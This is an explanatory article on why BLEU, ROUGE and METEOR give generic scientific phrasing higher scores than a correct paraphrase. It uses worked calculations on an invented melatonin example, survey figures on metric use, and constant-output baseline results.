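# Why n-gram overlap metrics reward generic phrasing in generated scientific text

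## Generated scientific sentences and the references they are scored against

An n-gram overlap metric grades a machine-written text by counting the words and short word sequences it shares with a text that a person wrote for the same purpose. Researchers built the four best-known metrics, BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and CIDEr, to grade translations, document summaries and photo captions, and now also apply them to scientific prose. This is awkward because much of a typical scientific sentence would fit almost any paper. "The study examined the effect of" can open a summary of a trial on sleep, on blood pressure or on crop yields. A machine that produces this opening will often match the human text word for word without conveying anything about the particular paper.

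### What the systems write

Language models now draft many of the short, formulaic texts that accompany a research paper. Five kinds appear often in the literature on scoring.

| Generated text | What the system works from | Human-written text used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Citation sentence, in which one paper describes another | Both papers, often only their abstracts | The sentence that the citing authors published |
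| One-sentence summary | A paper or its abstract | A summary by the authors or another reader |
| Conclusion of a medical review | Reports of the trials under review | The conclusion that the reviewers published |
| Figure caption | The figure, sometimes with the paragraphs that discuss it | The published caption |
| Paper introduction | Title, abstract and related papers | The published introduction |

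For most of these tasks, the published literature already contains a human-written version, so researchers can collect thousands of examples without paying anyone to write them. In *Automatic Generation of Titles for Research Papers Using Language Models*, Rehman, Sanyal and Chattopadhyay (2026) gathered abstracts and titles from 10,147 computer science papers and 3,473 social science papers, and treated each paper's original title as the correct answer.

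A paper's published title was not written as a reference for scoring generated titles. It is one of many possible good titles, and the same is true of the paper's introduction and of any sentence that cites the paper.

### Why authors score by formula

Judging a generated scientific sentence by hand takes someone who can read the paper and tell whether the sentence is true of it. Almost anyone can judge a photo caption, but judging the conclusion of a review of blood pressure drugs takes a clinician or someone with nearly the same expertise, and clinicians are expensive and busy.

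Expert raters are scarce even when researchers study their own field. Garg, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Towards AI-Assisted Research Writing*, had language models write introductions for 3,900 papers from two 2025 conferences. They kept to machine learning, their own field, because expert raters are hard to recruit, and three of them rated 80 introductions themselves, with one rater per paper. Their automatic metrics covered five models on all 3,900 papers, or 19,500 introductions for a single style of prompt. *Expert Preference-based Evaluation of Automated Related Work Generation* (2025) has a test set of just 50 papers, all from language processing and computer vision, a choice made partly to keep a study with expert judges feasible.

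Human ratings also can't be reused, which *An Ensemble Model with Attention Based Mechanism for Image Captioning* (2025) gives as a main reason for using formulas. Once developers change their system, it produces new sentences, and the old ratings no longer apply. Developers can rerun a formula in seconds, and it returns the same number for the same text.

Human studies don't guarantee sound results either. In *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation*, Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues reviewed 314 papers on image captioning and found that 94 used human judges. Only 19 of those 94 reported whether their differences were statistically significant, and only 6 reported how far the judges agreed.

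### The terms

The *candidate* is the machine-generated text being evaluated. The *reference* is the human-written text that the metric compares the candidate with. An *n-gram* is a sequence of n consecutive words, so a unigram is one word and a bigram is two.

*Precision* is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference, and *recall* is the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the candidate. Suppose the reference is "light delays sleep" and the candidate is "light delays sleep in rats". Three of the candidate's five unigrams occur in the reference, so unigram precision is 3/5. All three of the reference's unigrams occur in the candidate, so unigram recall is 3/3. Two of the candidate's four bigrams ("light delays", "delays sleep", "sleep in", "in rats") occur in the reference, so bigram precision is 2/4, while bigram recall is 2/2. Adding extra words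 to a candidate lowers its precision, and leaving out parts of the reference lowers its recall.

A *stock phrase* is a word sequence that fits most papers in a field and identifies nothing specific about any of them, such as "the study examined the". A *content term* is a word or phrase that identifies what a particular paper studied, did or found, such as "melatonin" in a paper on melatonin. The boundary is not always sharp, since "randomized controlled trial" is close to a stock phrase in a medical journal but a content term in a journal of education. Plain precision and recall do not distinguish between the two.

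### Where the four metrics came from

Two of the four metrics, BLEU and METEOR, came from machine translation. Papineni and colleagues published BLEU in 2002 as a measure of n-gram precision. Banerjee and Lavie published METEOR in 2005, which gives recall more weight than precision and counts synonyms as matches. Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004 to evaluate summaries, mainly by recall. CIDEr, published by Vedantam and colleagues in 2015, is the only one of the four that began in image captioning, and it gives rare phrases more weight than common ones. *SPICE* (2016), which introduces a competing caption metric, describes how caption researchers had borrowed the other three. By the time of *JaSPICE* (2023), which presents a Japanese version of SPICE, all four were considered standard for captions.

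Summarizing a paper is quite different from these tasks. A source sentence determines nearly everything a good translation must contain, so two competent translations tend to share many words. Condensing a ten-page paper into one sentence requires choosing what to mention as well as how to phrase it, so two good summaries may have little in common beyond a conventional opening.

### How widely researchers still use them

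The most direct count of how many papers use n-gram overlap metrics comes from image captioning. Berger and colleagues list in an appendix which classes of metric each of their 314 papers used, and 303 of the papers (96.5%) used at least one from the class they label lexical similarity. That class includes BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE and CIDEr but also a few rarer measures, so the share of papers using at least one of these four is at most 96.5%, and probably close to it. The survey found 71 automatic metrics in the literature from 2010 to 2024, but these four and SPICE have dominated since 2015, and alternatives have gained ground only in the last few years.

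Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) studied text generation more broadly in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, using language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 conference papers published between 2020 and 2025. About 95% of the papers used an automatic metric. BLEU appeared in 81.5% of the translation papers. The most common metrics in summarization were ROUGE and BERTScore, a newer metric that compares numerical representations of words in context rather than their spelling.

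CIDEr was designed to favor rare phrases, but researchers outside image captioning seldom use it. Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, read 110 papers from two 2023 conferences and recorded 634 uses of a metric, with some papers contributing several. BLEU accounted for 95 of these uses, ROUGE for 92, METEOR for 27 and CIDEr for 8.

ROUGE is the most common metric in earlier research on citation sentences, according to *Systematic Task Exploration with LLMs* (2024), which also uses it. *LitLLMs, LLMs for Literature Review* (2024) uses ROUGE on generated related-work sections. Garg and colleagues report ROUGE, BLEU and METEOR for generated introductions, and Rehman and colleagues report ROUGE and METEOR for generated titles. All four teams add at least one metric meant to capture similarity of meaning. Garg and colleagues say they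 include ROUGE mostly so that readers can compare the results with older papers.

Overlap metrics remain in use largely because they make results comparable. Yang and colleagues call this persistence "metric inertia" and attribute it partly to the data. Older datasets usually have a single reference per item, and an overlap metric is a fast and repeatable way to use it. Habit also plays a part. Of the 634 metric uses that Schmidtová and colleagues recorded, 486 had no stated reason, and another 65 were justified on the grounds that earlier work had used the metric.

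So far, researchers have mostly added language models as judges of generated text without dropping the older formulas. In the papers that Yang and colleagues analyzed, the share using a language model as judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the language model's judgments against people's. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reports a lower figure for human evaluation because it counts papers on all topics. That share has stayed near 20% even as papers on generating long texts grew from around 30% of the total to 50% in 2025, so people are assessing a smaller part of a growing amount of generated text.

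A metric's popularity is weak evidence that it works. Berger and colleagues also compared metric scores with human ratings, including a set of photo captions rated by a small group of native speakers. On that set, where 100 would be perfect agreement, the correlations were 30.8 for the usual four-word version of BLEU, 32.3 for ROUGE, 41.8 for METEOR and 43.9 for CIDEr. The best single newer metric reached 56.4. These captions describe photographs rather than scientific work, and a correlation does not show which matching words made a metric's scores misleading. An example small enough to count by hand helps to show that.

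### An example to count with

All the calculations in the following sections use the same invented paper. Its title is "Melatonin and sleep onset in adolescents", and there is one human-written sentence about it and two machine-written ones:

- **Reference A:** "the study examined the effect of melatonin on sleep onset in adolescents"
- **Candidate 1:** "the study examined the effect of exercise on blood pressure in adults"
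- **Candidate 2:** "here we test whether taking melatonin helps adolescents to fall asleep sooner"

Each sentence has twelve words, so length gives neither candidate an advantage. The contrast between the candidates is deliberate. Candidate 1 keeps the whole frame of Reference A but replaces every content term, with exercise in place of melatonin, blood pressure in place of sleep onset, and adults in place of adolescents. It is a plausible sentence, but about a different paper. Candidate 2 keeps almost none of the frame, but it names the hormone and the age group, and "fall asleep sooner" is sleep onset in everyday words.

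Anyone who had seen the title and needed a sentence for a literature review would choose Candidate 2 and fix its opening, because Candidate 1, though better in scientific style, is false. The opening of Candidate 2, "Here we test", would look odd in a citation sentence, which describes somebody else's work. "Helps" also suggests a benefit where the reference has the neutral "effect", though "whether" mostly removes that suggestion.

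## How BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR count matching words

Candidate 1 has eight words in common with Reference A: "the" (twice), "study", "examined", "effect", "of", "on" and "in". Candidate 2 has two, "melatonin" and "adolescents". BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR all start from matches like these but convert them into a score between 0 and 1 in different ways. In their original forms, all three give the false sentence at least four times the score of the true one. The calculations below ignore capital letters and punctuation.

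### BLEU

The formula for BLEU is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where p₁ is the candidate's unigram precision, p₂ its bigram precision, and so on up to sequences of four words. BP is the "brevity penalty", which lowers the score of candidates that are too short.

BLEU "clips" each precision by counting a word at most as often as the reference contains it. With several references, the limit is the highest count in any one of them. Without clipping, the candidate "the the the the" would have perfect unigram precision against Reference A, because every one of its words occurs there. Reference A contains "the" only twice, so the clipped precision is 2/4. Clipping keeps a system from raising its score by repetition, but common words used in normal numbers still get full credit. Candidate 1 uses "the" twice, as the reference does, and both uses count.

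| Length | Candidate 1's matching n-grams | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | the, study, examined, the, effect, of, on, in | 8/12 | 2/12 |
| 2 words | the study, study examined, examined the, the effect, effect of | 5/11 | 0/11 |
| 3 words | the study examined, study examined the, examined the effect, the effect of | 4/10 | 0/10 |
| 4 words | the study examined the, study examined the effect, examined the effect of | 3/9 | 0/9 |

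BLEU combines the four precisions by taking their geometric mean, which is the fourth root of their product. For Candidate 1, the product is 0.0404 and its fourth root is 0.45.

BLEU includes a brevity penalty because precision alone favors short texts. The penalty is 1 when the candidate is longer than the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the candidate. Both candidates have twelve words, like the reference, so the penalty is 1 and their scores don't change. The first six words of Candidate 1, "the study examined the effect of", are an unfinished sentence that doesn't mention a drug or a population. Every n-gram in this fragment occurs in Reference A, so all four precisions are 1, and the BLEU score equals the penalty, e^(1 − 12/6), or 0.37.

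Candidate 2 gets 0 because it has no matching bigram, and a single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero. This score is partly the result of misusing BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues designed for whole test sets. The formula adds up the matches from all sentences before dividing, and a large test set nearly always contains some four-word matches. Long matches are rare in single sentences, and Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) warn in *Microsoft COCO Captions* that BLEU performs poorly at the sentence level.

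Researchers who want BLEU scores for single sentences usually apply smoothing, which replaces the zeros with small positive values. One common method adds one to both the number of matches and the total for bigrams and longer sequences. Candidate 2's precisions become 2/12, 1/12, 1/11 and 1/10, and its score rises to 0.11. The same method raises Candidate 1's score to 0.50, so Candidate 1 still ranks higher.

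Pooling doesn't change much either. If a test set consisted of only these two candidates, each scored against Reference A, the pooled precisions would be 10/24, 5/22, 4/20 and 3/18, for a BLEU score of 0.24. Every match longer than one word would come from the false sentence, and the true one would mostly add to the denominators.

BLEU also ignores where in the sentence a match occurs. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, pointed out that one can cut a candidate wherever two neighboring words don't form a matching bigram, shuffle the pieces, and get at least the same score. A candidate with k words and b matching bigrams has (k − b)! such orderings. Candidate 1 has twelve words and five matching bigrams, all in the stock phrase, so it can be cut into seven pieces and reordered in 5,040 ways with that phrase intact.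 One of these orderings is "In adults blood on exercise pressure the study examined the effect of", which still has a BLEU score of 0.45.

### ROUGE

Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, defined several versions of the metric. The simplest, ROUGE-N, is n-gram recall:

ROUGE-N = reference n-grams that the candidate matches / all n-grams in the reference

Candidate 1 scores 8/12, or 0.67, on ROUGE-1 and 5/11, or 0.45, on ROUGE-2. Candidate 2 scores 2/12, or 0.17, on ROUGE-1 and 0 on ROUGE-2. Many papers report a ROUGE F-score, which averages precision and recall. Here the F-scores are the same as the scores above, because the candidates and the reference are equally long, so precision equals recall.

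ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Lin compares the reference "police killed the gunman" with two candidates, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each candidate has one matching bigram ("the gunman"), so ROUGE-2 scores them equally, although the second reverses who killed whom. The longest common subsequence is "police the gunman" for the first candidate and "the gunman" for the second, so their ROUGE-L scores are 3/4 and 2/4.

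This sensitivity to order does not lower Candidate 1's score, because its words are in the right order, even though they belong to a different paper. Its longest common subsequence with Reference A is "the study examined the effect of on in", which is eight words, so its ROUGE-L is 8/12, or 0.67. For Candidate 2, the subsequence is "melatonin adolescents" and ROUGE-L is 0.17.

Lin also proposed two variants that appear less often in papers. ROUGE-W gives extra credit to consecutive matches, whereas ROUGE-L scores four matching words the same whether they are adjacent or scattered. In one version, a run of k matching words counts k², and a final square root undoes the squaring. Candidate 1 matches a run of six words and two isolated words, so its score is the square root of (36 + 1 + 1)/144, or 0.51. Candidate 2 gets 0.12. ROUGE-S counts matching pairs of words that appear in the same order,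 however far apart. Reference A has 66 pairs. Candidate 1 matches 28 of them, for a recall of 0.42, and Candidate 2 matches only "melatonin … adolescents", for 0.02. Both variants widen the gap in favor of the false sentence here, although they make sense for telling a fluent summary from a scrambled one.

Whether more references help depends on what they share. Lin's general formula for ROUGE-N adds up the matches over all references, which gives more weight to n-grams that several of them contain. Lin considered this desirable because a good summary should resemble the consensus. But if three people each wrote a sentence about the melatonin paper, the phrase most likely to appear in all three, apart from "melatonin", might well be "the effect of". The ROUGE package partly avoids the problem by comparing the candidate with each reference separately and using the best score.

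### METEOR

Banerjee and Lavie (2005) designed METEOR to fix several faults they saw in BLEU. BLEU ignores recall, and its geometric mean produces meaningless zeros for single sentences. It also counts n-grams without pairing specific words in the two texts, which in their view can produce false matches, "particularly for common function words" such as "the" and "of".

METEOR therefore begins by building an *alignment*, in which each word of the candidate pairs with at most one word of the reference. It does this in three stages:

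1. Pair identical words.
2. Pair words that have the same stem, so that "computers" matches "computer".
3. Pair synonyms, using WordNet, a database that groups English words by shared meaning.

Each stage considers only the words that earlier stages left unpaired. If several alignments are possible, METEOR takes the one with the most pairs. If there is a tie, it takes the one with the fewest crossings between the lines that would connect paired words if one sentence were written above the other. In Candidate 1, this rule pairs the first "the" with the reference's first "the" and the second "the" with the reference's second.

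The next step is to compute precision P and recall R from the paired words and combine them:

Fmean = 10PR / (R + 9P)

This weighted average puts nearly all the weight on recall, so the six-word fragment "the study examined the effect of", with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, has an Fmean of 0.53. Banerjee and Lavie had good evidence for this weighting. On seven Chinese-to-English translation systems, recall alone correlated at 0.941 with human ratings, against 0.817 for BLEU. Recall is useful in translation because a translation should cover everything in the source. In scientific text, the heavy weight on recall also rewards a candidate for covering the reference's stock phrases.

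The last step lowers the score for matches that are scattered:

Penalty = 0.5 × (chunks / matched words)³

Score = Fmean × (1 − Penalty)

A chunk is a run of paired words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts. Banerjee and Lavie compare "the president spoke to the audience" with "the president then spoke to the audience". All six words of the first sentence match, and they form two chunks because "then" separates "president" from "spoke" in the second.

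Candidate 1 has eight matched words in three chunks: the opening six words, "on", and "in". Its penalty is 0.5 × (3/8)³, or 0.026, and its score is 0.67 × 0.974, or 0.65. Candidate 2's two matched words are separate chunks, so its penalty is 0.5, the maximum, and its score is 0.17 × 0.5, or 0.08.

The synonym stage could raise that score a little. WordNet lists "test" and "examine" together in one of their senses, and METEOR accepts a pair if the two words share any sense, without checking which sense the sentence uses. Banerjee and Lavie call this "a poor-man's synonymy detection algorithm". If "test" pairs with "examined", Candidate 2 has three matches in three chunks and scores 0.13. The match is reasonable, since the words mean nearly the same thing here, but it gives Candidate 2 credit for a word that says nothing specific about the paper. Its most informative phrase, "fall asleep sooner",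 still gets no credit, because none of those words is a synonym of "sleep" or "onset".

It is not entirely clear how the original METEOR treated function words. The worked example about the president pairs "the" and "to", and the scores above are calculated the same way. But Banerjee and Lavie say that in their experiments, the stage that matches identical words skipped a list of "stop words", mostly function words. If METEOR skips "the", "of", "on" and "in" but still counts them in the sentence lengths, Candidate 1 has three matches ("study", "examined" and "effect") in two chunks. Its score falls to 0.21, still well above Candidate 2's 0.08 or 0.13.

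| Metric | Candidate 1 (false) | "the study examined the effect of" alone | Candidate 2 (true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0 |
| BLEU with add-one smoothing | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L (recall) | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| METEOR (2005) | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.08, or 0.13 with the synonym |

Even the bare fragment beats Candidate 2 on every metric.

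### Common and rare words count the same

Only four of Reference A's twelve words, "melatonin", "sleep", "onset" and "adolescents", identify the paper. The other eight would fit thousands of papers. ROUGE-1 gives each word one twelfth of the total, so a candidate that matches only the eight generic words gets 0.67, while one that matches only the four content words gets 0.33. The generic words count for more in total only because people write scientific sentences with more generic words than content words.

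ROUGE-2 favors generic wording more heavily. Of the reference's eleven bigrams, five contain only generic words and one, "sleep onset", contains only content words. The other five pair a content word with a generic one, like "of melatonin", so a candidate matches them only if it contains both the content term and the neighboring preposition.

Callison-Burch and colleagues made the same complaint about BLEU in translation, that leaving out a word that carries the meaning lowers the score no more than leaving out a function word. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (Sai, Mohankumar and Khapra, 2020) gives an example in which the reference describes grapefruit as the speaker's "most loved fruit". One candidate is wrong because it says "most expensive" instead, but is otherwise identical. Another is right, but it says "my favorite fruit", drops an article or two and ends with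 a synonym. Counted by hand, ROUGE-1 is 13/14, or 0.93, for the wrong translation and 9/14, or 0.64, for the right one.

Most words in a translated sentence usually carry some content. In Reference A, two thirds of the words are generic, so a candidate can get every content word wrong and still score well.

### A stock phrase matches as an unbroken run

Candidate 1 beats Candidate 2 by eight matching words to two because every word has equal weight. The gaps in ROUGE-2 and BLEU are even larger because six of those eight words stand next to each other.

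A run of k matching words contains k unigrams, k − 1 bigrams, k − 2 trigrams and k − 3 four-grams. The six matching words that open Candidate 1, the false sentence, therefore produce 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 18 matches. Its isolated matches, "on" and "in", bring the total to 20. Candidate 2, the true sentence, has only 2 matches, "melatonin" and "adolescents".

METEOR doesn't count longer n-grams, but its penalty has a similar effect. The penalty lowers Candidate 1's score by less than 3% because its matches include a long run, but it halves Candidate 2's score. If each of Candidate 1's eight matches were a separate chunk, the penalty would be 0.5 and the score would drop from 0.65 to 0.33.

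Developers had good reason to reward runs of matching words, since a long match in a translation suggests that the system has put its words in a sensible order. BLEU uses longer n-grams as an indirect test of grammar. But the evidence that METEOR's penalty helps is modest. Adding it raised the average sentence-level correlation with human ratings from 0.340 to 0.347 on Arabic translations and from 0.327 to 0.331 on Chinese ones.

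A content phrase can also match as a run. The second half of Reference A, "melatonin on sleep onset in adolescents", is also six words long. A twelve-word candidate that opened with six non-matching words and then reproduced this half exactly would also get 18 matches from its run, and its BLEU score would be 0.42. Candidate 1 scores slightly higher, at 0.45, because it also matches "on" and "in". So a candidate that reproduces the reference's whole description of the paper scores lower than one that reproduces only the frame and two prepositions.

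That candidate would also be much harder to produce. A system can learn the conventional opening from other papers, but the content phrase has many equally good versions, such as "melatonin and how quickly teenagers fall asleep" or "the time adolescents take to fall asleep after melatonin". Even a system that understood the paper perfectly would have to guess which one the reference uses.

### A correct paraphrase gets almost no credit

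Candidate 2 matches only two words out of twelve because it paraphrases most of the reference. BLEU and ROUGE cannot match "fall asleep sooner" with "sleep onset", or "here we test whether" with "the study examined". METEOR can match single words that are synonyms, but not phrases with different structures.

The same problem occurs in the output of real systems. Callison-Burch and colleagues compared two machine-assisted translations of an Arabic news sentence about an Iranian minister who was going to boycott a conference. The translations had similar numbers of matches with the four references: 27 and 24 unigrams, 20 and 19 bigrams, 15 trigrams each, and 10 and 12 four-word sequences. Two judges rated how much of the meaning each translation kept, on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave the translation with 27 matching words a 3 and a 2, and the one with 24 a 5 and a 4. The lower-rated translation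 never made clear that the minister was staying away. The higher-rated one said he "will not attend", but got no credit for it because the reference had "would boycott".

People also describe the same thing in different words. Chen and colleagues collected one extra human caption for each photo in their test set and scored it against five other human captions of the same photo. The extra captions scored 0.217 on BLEU and 0.252 on METEOR. Candidate 1, a false sentence with a single reference, has a BLEU score about twice as high. The comparison is rough, because the captions were scored as a pooled test set and photo captions have fewer conventional openings, but it suggests how little exact wording two competent writers share without a set formula to follow.

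The traditional remedy is to add references. When each photo had 40 reference captions instead of five, the BLEU score of the extra human captions rose from 0.217 to 0.471, because more of the valid wordings appeared among the references. Adding references is rarely possible for scientific text, because a paper usually has only one published version.

### Removing function words

The obvious fix is to delete function words from both texts before counting. Lin tested this on news summaries from three years of a US government evaluation, using a standard list of words to remove. He compared each system's average ROUGE score with its average score from human judges, who estimated how much of a human summary's content the system's summary covered.

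With a single reference, deleting function words raised the correlation for ROUGE-1 on 100-word summaries of groups of news articles from 0.48 to 0.86 in 2001, from 0.66 to 0.77 in 2002 and from 0.58 to 0.71 in 2003. Lin concluded that the deletion usually helped. But for summaries of around ten words, which are closer in length to a citation sentence, the correlation fell from 0.96 to 0.90 on single articles and from 0.71 to 0.49 on groups of articles, although only six systems took part in the latter test. Headline-like summaries have few function words to begin with, so deleting them may not remove much noise.

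Without "the", "of", "on" and "in", Reference A becomes "study examined effect melatonin sleep onset adolescents", which has seven words. Candidate 1 becomes "study examined effect exercise blood pressure adults" and matches three of the seven, so its ROUGE-1 falls from 0.67 to 0.43. If "here", "we", "whether" and "to" are also removed, Candidate 2 becomes "test taking melatonin helps adolescents fall asleep sooner". It matches two of the seven, so its ROUGE-1 rises from 0.17 to 0.29. As an F-score, its ROUGE-1 is 0.27, because the candidate has eight words left.

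The false sentence still scores higher, but the ratio has fallen from 4:1 to about 3:2. No general list of function words would include "study", "examined" and "effect", yet they are as uninformative in this sentence as "the" and "of".

Deletion also affects longer n-grams because it closes the gaps between the remaining words. The original run of six words becomes an unbroken run of three, "study examined effect". ROUGE-2 is then 2/6, or 0.33, for Candidate 1 and stays at 0 for Candidate 2.

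Function words probably make up most of the text that any two news summaries share regardless of topic, so ignoring a short list of them removes most of the credit for these matches. Scientific texts on different topics also share many words that look like content words.

### A lower weight for function words in METEOR

Later versions of METEOR keep function words but give them less weight than content words. Denkowski and Lavie (2011) introduced this change in *Meteor 1.3* because, when two translations differ by a single word, a wrong main verb is usually a worse mistake than a wrong article. Earlier versions counted both mistakes equally.

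The new weight, δ (delta), applies to content words, and function words get 1 − δ. Precision is the total weight of the candidate's matched words divided by the total weight of all its words, and recall is the same calculation for the reference. Denkowski and Lavie chose δ and the other settings by searching for the values that made the scores agree best with human rankings of translations. For English, they had 45,272 rankings and the best δ was 0.75, so a content word counts three times as much as a function word. In the other four languages, the best δ ranged from 0.55 for German to 0.80 for Czech and Spanish. All of these values are above 0.5, which suggests that people who compare translations care more about content words.

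By this definition, Reference A has seven content words and five function words, for a total weight of 7 × 0.75 + 5 × 0.25 = 6.5. Candidate 1 matches "study", "examined" and "effect" at 0.75 each and all five function words at 0.25 each, for a matched weight of 3.5. Precision and recall are both 3.5/6.5, or 0.54, down from 0.67 with equal weights.

Meteor 1.3 also changed the penalty for scattered matches. For English it is now 0.6 × (chunks / matched words)^0.2. The small exponent makes the penalty high even when there are few chunks. Candidate 1 loses 49% of its score, against less than 3% in the 2005 version, and Candidate 2 loses 60%, so the unbroken run has lost most of its advantage. Candidate 1 scores about 0.27 and Candidate 2 about 0.09, or 0.13 if "test" pairs with "examined". Most of Candidate 1's fall from 0.65 comes from the new penalty, and a smaller part from the lower weight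 for function words.

The ranking is the same for every value of δ. Even at δ = 1, where function words have no weight, Candidate 1 matches three of the reference's seven content words and Candidate 2 matches two. Candidate 2 still scores lower with its synonym pair included, because Meteor 1.3 counts an English synonym as only 0.8 of a match.

METEOR's weighting is limited because it identifies function words by frequency alone. Denkowski and Lavie counted words in a large collection of European Parliament proceedings and news text, and listed every word that made up at least one in 1,000 of the total. The English list has 93 entries, some of them punctuation marks. METEOR treats any word not on the list as a content word, so "study" has the same weight as "melatonin".

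Later versions of METEOR also match longer phrases using a table of paraphrases, and this could help Candidate 2. The English table in Meteor 1.3 has 5.27 million pairs of phrases. Denkowski and Lavie built it from translated text by treating two English phrases as paraphrases if they translate the same foreign phrase. The table would pair "fall asleep" with "sleep onset" only if translators had used both for the same expression, which seems unlikely in parliamentary debates and news.

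*Meteor Universal* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2014) automates the listing of function words for any language, drawing them from whatever translated text a developer has. The same method could be run on scientific abstracts. "Study" might well pass the threshold of one word in 1,000 there, but "examined" and "effect" are less likely to, since few individual verbs or nouns are that common.

In the example, the true sentence, Candidate 2, matches more words than the other candidate only if at least two of the three generic words stop counting. If function words had zero weight and only "study" were added to the function word list, each candidate would match two of the reference's six remaining words. If "examined" were added too, Candidate 2 would match two of the remaining five and the other candidate would match one.

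A longer list would eventually cover the filler words, but it would also include words that matter. "Effect" is filler in "the effect of melatonin" and part of the finding in "melatonin had no effect", and a single threshold has to treat it the same way in both. CIDEr avoids a fixed list by giving each n-gram a weight that falls gradually as the n-gram becomes more common in the collection.

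## Why a sentence that fits every paper gets a good average score

Candidate 1 outscores Candidate 2 against one reference, but researchers usually report an average over hundreds or thousands of papers. Although averaging evens out lucky and unlucky matches, a stock phrase keeps its advantage because it matches a large share of the references in any test set. A correct content term can match only the reference for its own paper, and only if the human author chose the same word.

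### The safest bet for an unsure system

A system that generates a scientific sentence can't know what the human author wrote. At best, it has a rough idea of which references are likely. Let p(r) be the probability that the reference is r. The candidate with the highest expected score is the sentence y that maximizes

Σ p(r) × metric(y, r), summed over all possible references r.

This is the average score of y over the possible references, weighted by how likely each one is. The formula doesn't depend on whether y is true, so a true sentence scores well only if it resembles the likely references.

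Suppose a system's input shows that a paper reports a medical trial but not which treatment the trial tested. There are 20 equally likely references, each naming a different treatment, and 12 of them contain the word "patients". The system has one word left to generate. Any treatment it names matches 1 of the 20 references, while "patients" matches 12. If every reference has twelve words, a match adds 1/12 to ROUGE-1, so the expected gain is about 0.004 for a named treatment and 0.05 for "patients".

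To maximize its expected score, the system should name a treatment only if it is more than 60% sure that the trial tested it. At 55%, the treatment is more likely to be right than wrong, but "patients" still has the higher expected score.

Longer n-grams make guessing content terms less attractive. A word in the middle of a sentence belongs to ten of the n-grams that BLEU counts (one unigram, two bigrams, three trigrams and four four-word sequences), and a wrong guess prevents all ten from matching. Stock phrases tend to appear whole, so one guess can match many n-grams. For example, a reference that begins "the study examined" has a good chance of continuing with "the effect of". Content terms require separate guesses. With 20 equally likely options each for the treatment, the outcome and the age group, the system would get all three right once in 8,000 attempts.

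Uncertainty about wording lowers a phrase's chance of matching, just as uncertainty about facts does. If "sleep onset" is one of five equally likely names for the outcome, each matches 20% of the time, a third as often as "patients".

In the extreme case, a system knows nothing about its input, so its p(r) is the same for every paper and the formula picks the same sentence every time. Researchers test this case with a *constant-output baseline*, submitting one fixed sentence as the answer to every input. Its score shows how much credit a system can earn without looking at the input.

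### One sentence for every input

Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020) ran this test on photo captions, video captions and dialogue in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*. For each dataset, they searched the training data for the sentence with the highest BLEU on the test set, then used it as the output for every test item. Each cell in the table gives the fixed sentence's score, followed by the score of the strongest system they list. BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L are on a scale of 0 to 100 here rather than 0 to 1.

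| Task | Fixed sentence | BLEU | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos (COCO) | "A pizza is sitting on top of a table" | 9.1 / 34.4 | 10.5 / 26.5 | 34.8 / 55.5 | 0.07 / 1.06 |
| Photos (Flickr30k) | "A man in a blue shirt standing in front of a building" | 12.2 / 27.1 | 11.6 / 21.7 | 32.7 / – | 0.07 / 0.58 |
| Videos (MSVD) | "A man is playing" | 30.6 / 47.9 | 23.4 / 35.0 | 59.7 / 71.5 | 0.15 / 0.78 |
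| Videos (VATEX) | "A man is working out in front of a group of people" | 14.0 / 39.1 | 13.6 / 25.8 | 34.6 / 53.3 | 0.05 / 0.73 |
| Dialogue (DailyDialog) | "Where do you want to go?" | 3.8 / 6.2 | 10.9 / 11.1 | 24.3 / 32.9 | 0.04 / 0.10 |
| Photos, in Japanese | "A person who is skiing stands" | 16.3 / 38.5 | 17.8 / – | 37.2 / 55.3 | 0.08 / 0.83 |
| Videos, in Chinese | "In a room, a man in black is dancing" | 21.7 / 32.6 | 27.7 / 32.5 | 48.6 / 56.7 | 0.06 / 0.64 |

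On the MSVD videos, the phrase "A man is playing" gets 64% of the strong system's BLEU score, 67% of its METEOR and 83% of its ROUGE-L, but only 19% of its CIDEr. Of the four metrics, CIDEr rewards such generic phrasing least on every dataset.

The fixed sentence even outscores real systems in two cases. In Japanese, it gets a BLEU of 16.3, compared with 12.7 for a system that captions photos in English and translates the result, although that system scores much higher on CIDEr (0.32 to 0.08). In dialogue, it gets a METEOR of 10.9, compared with 9.7 for a basic neural model.

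The BLEU scores in the table are the highest that any single training sentence could get, because the search used the test references, which developers normally can't see. Searching for high scores on the other metrics might find sentences that do better on them.

Some of the winning sentences are quite specific. "A pizza is sitting on top of a table" must be false of nearly all the 5,000 test photos, and it presumably scores well because "sitting on top of a" matches parts of many captions. Caglayan and colleagues note that the chosen sentences almost never occur in the test references, so their scores come from matching fragments, as Candidate 1's does.

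### Human text can score below system output

The expected-score formula also suggests that a good system could outscore people. A person describing a photo picks a detail and words it in their own way, while a system can aim for wording that overlaps well, on average, with what everyone might write.

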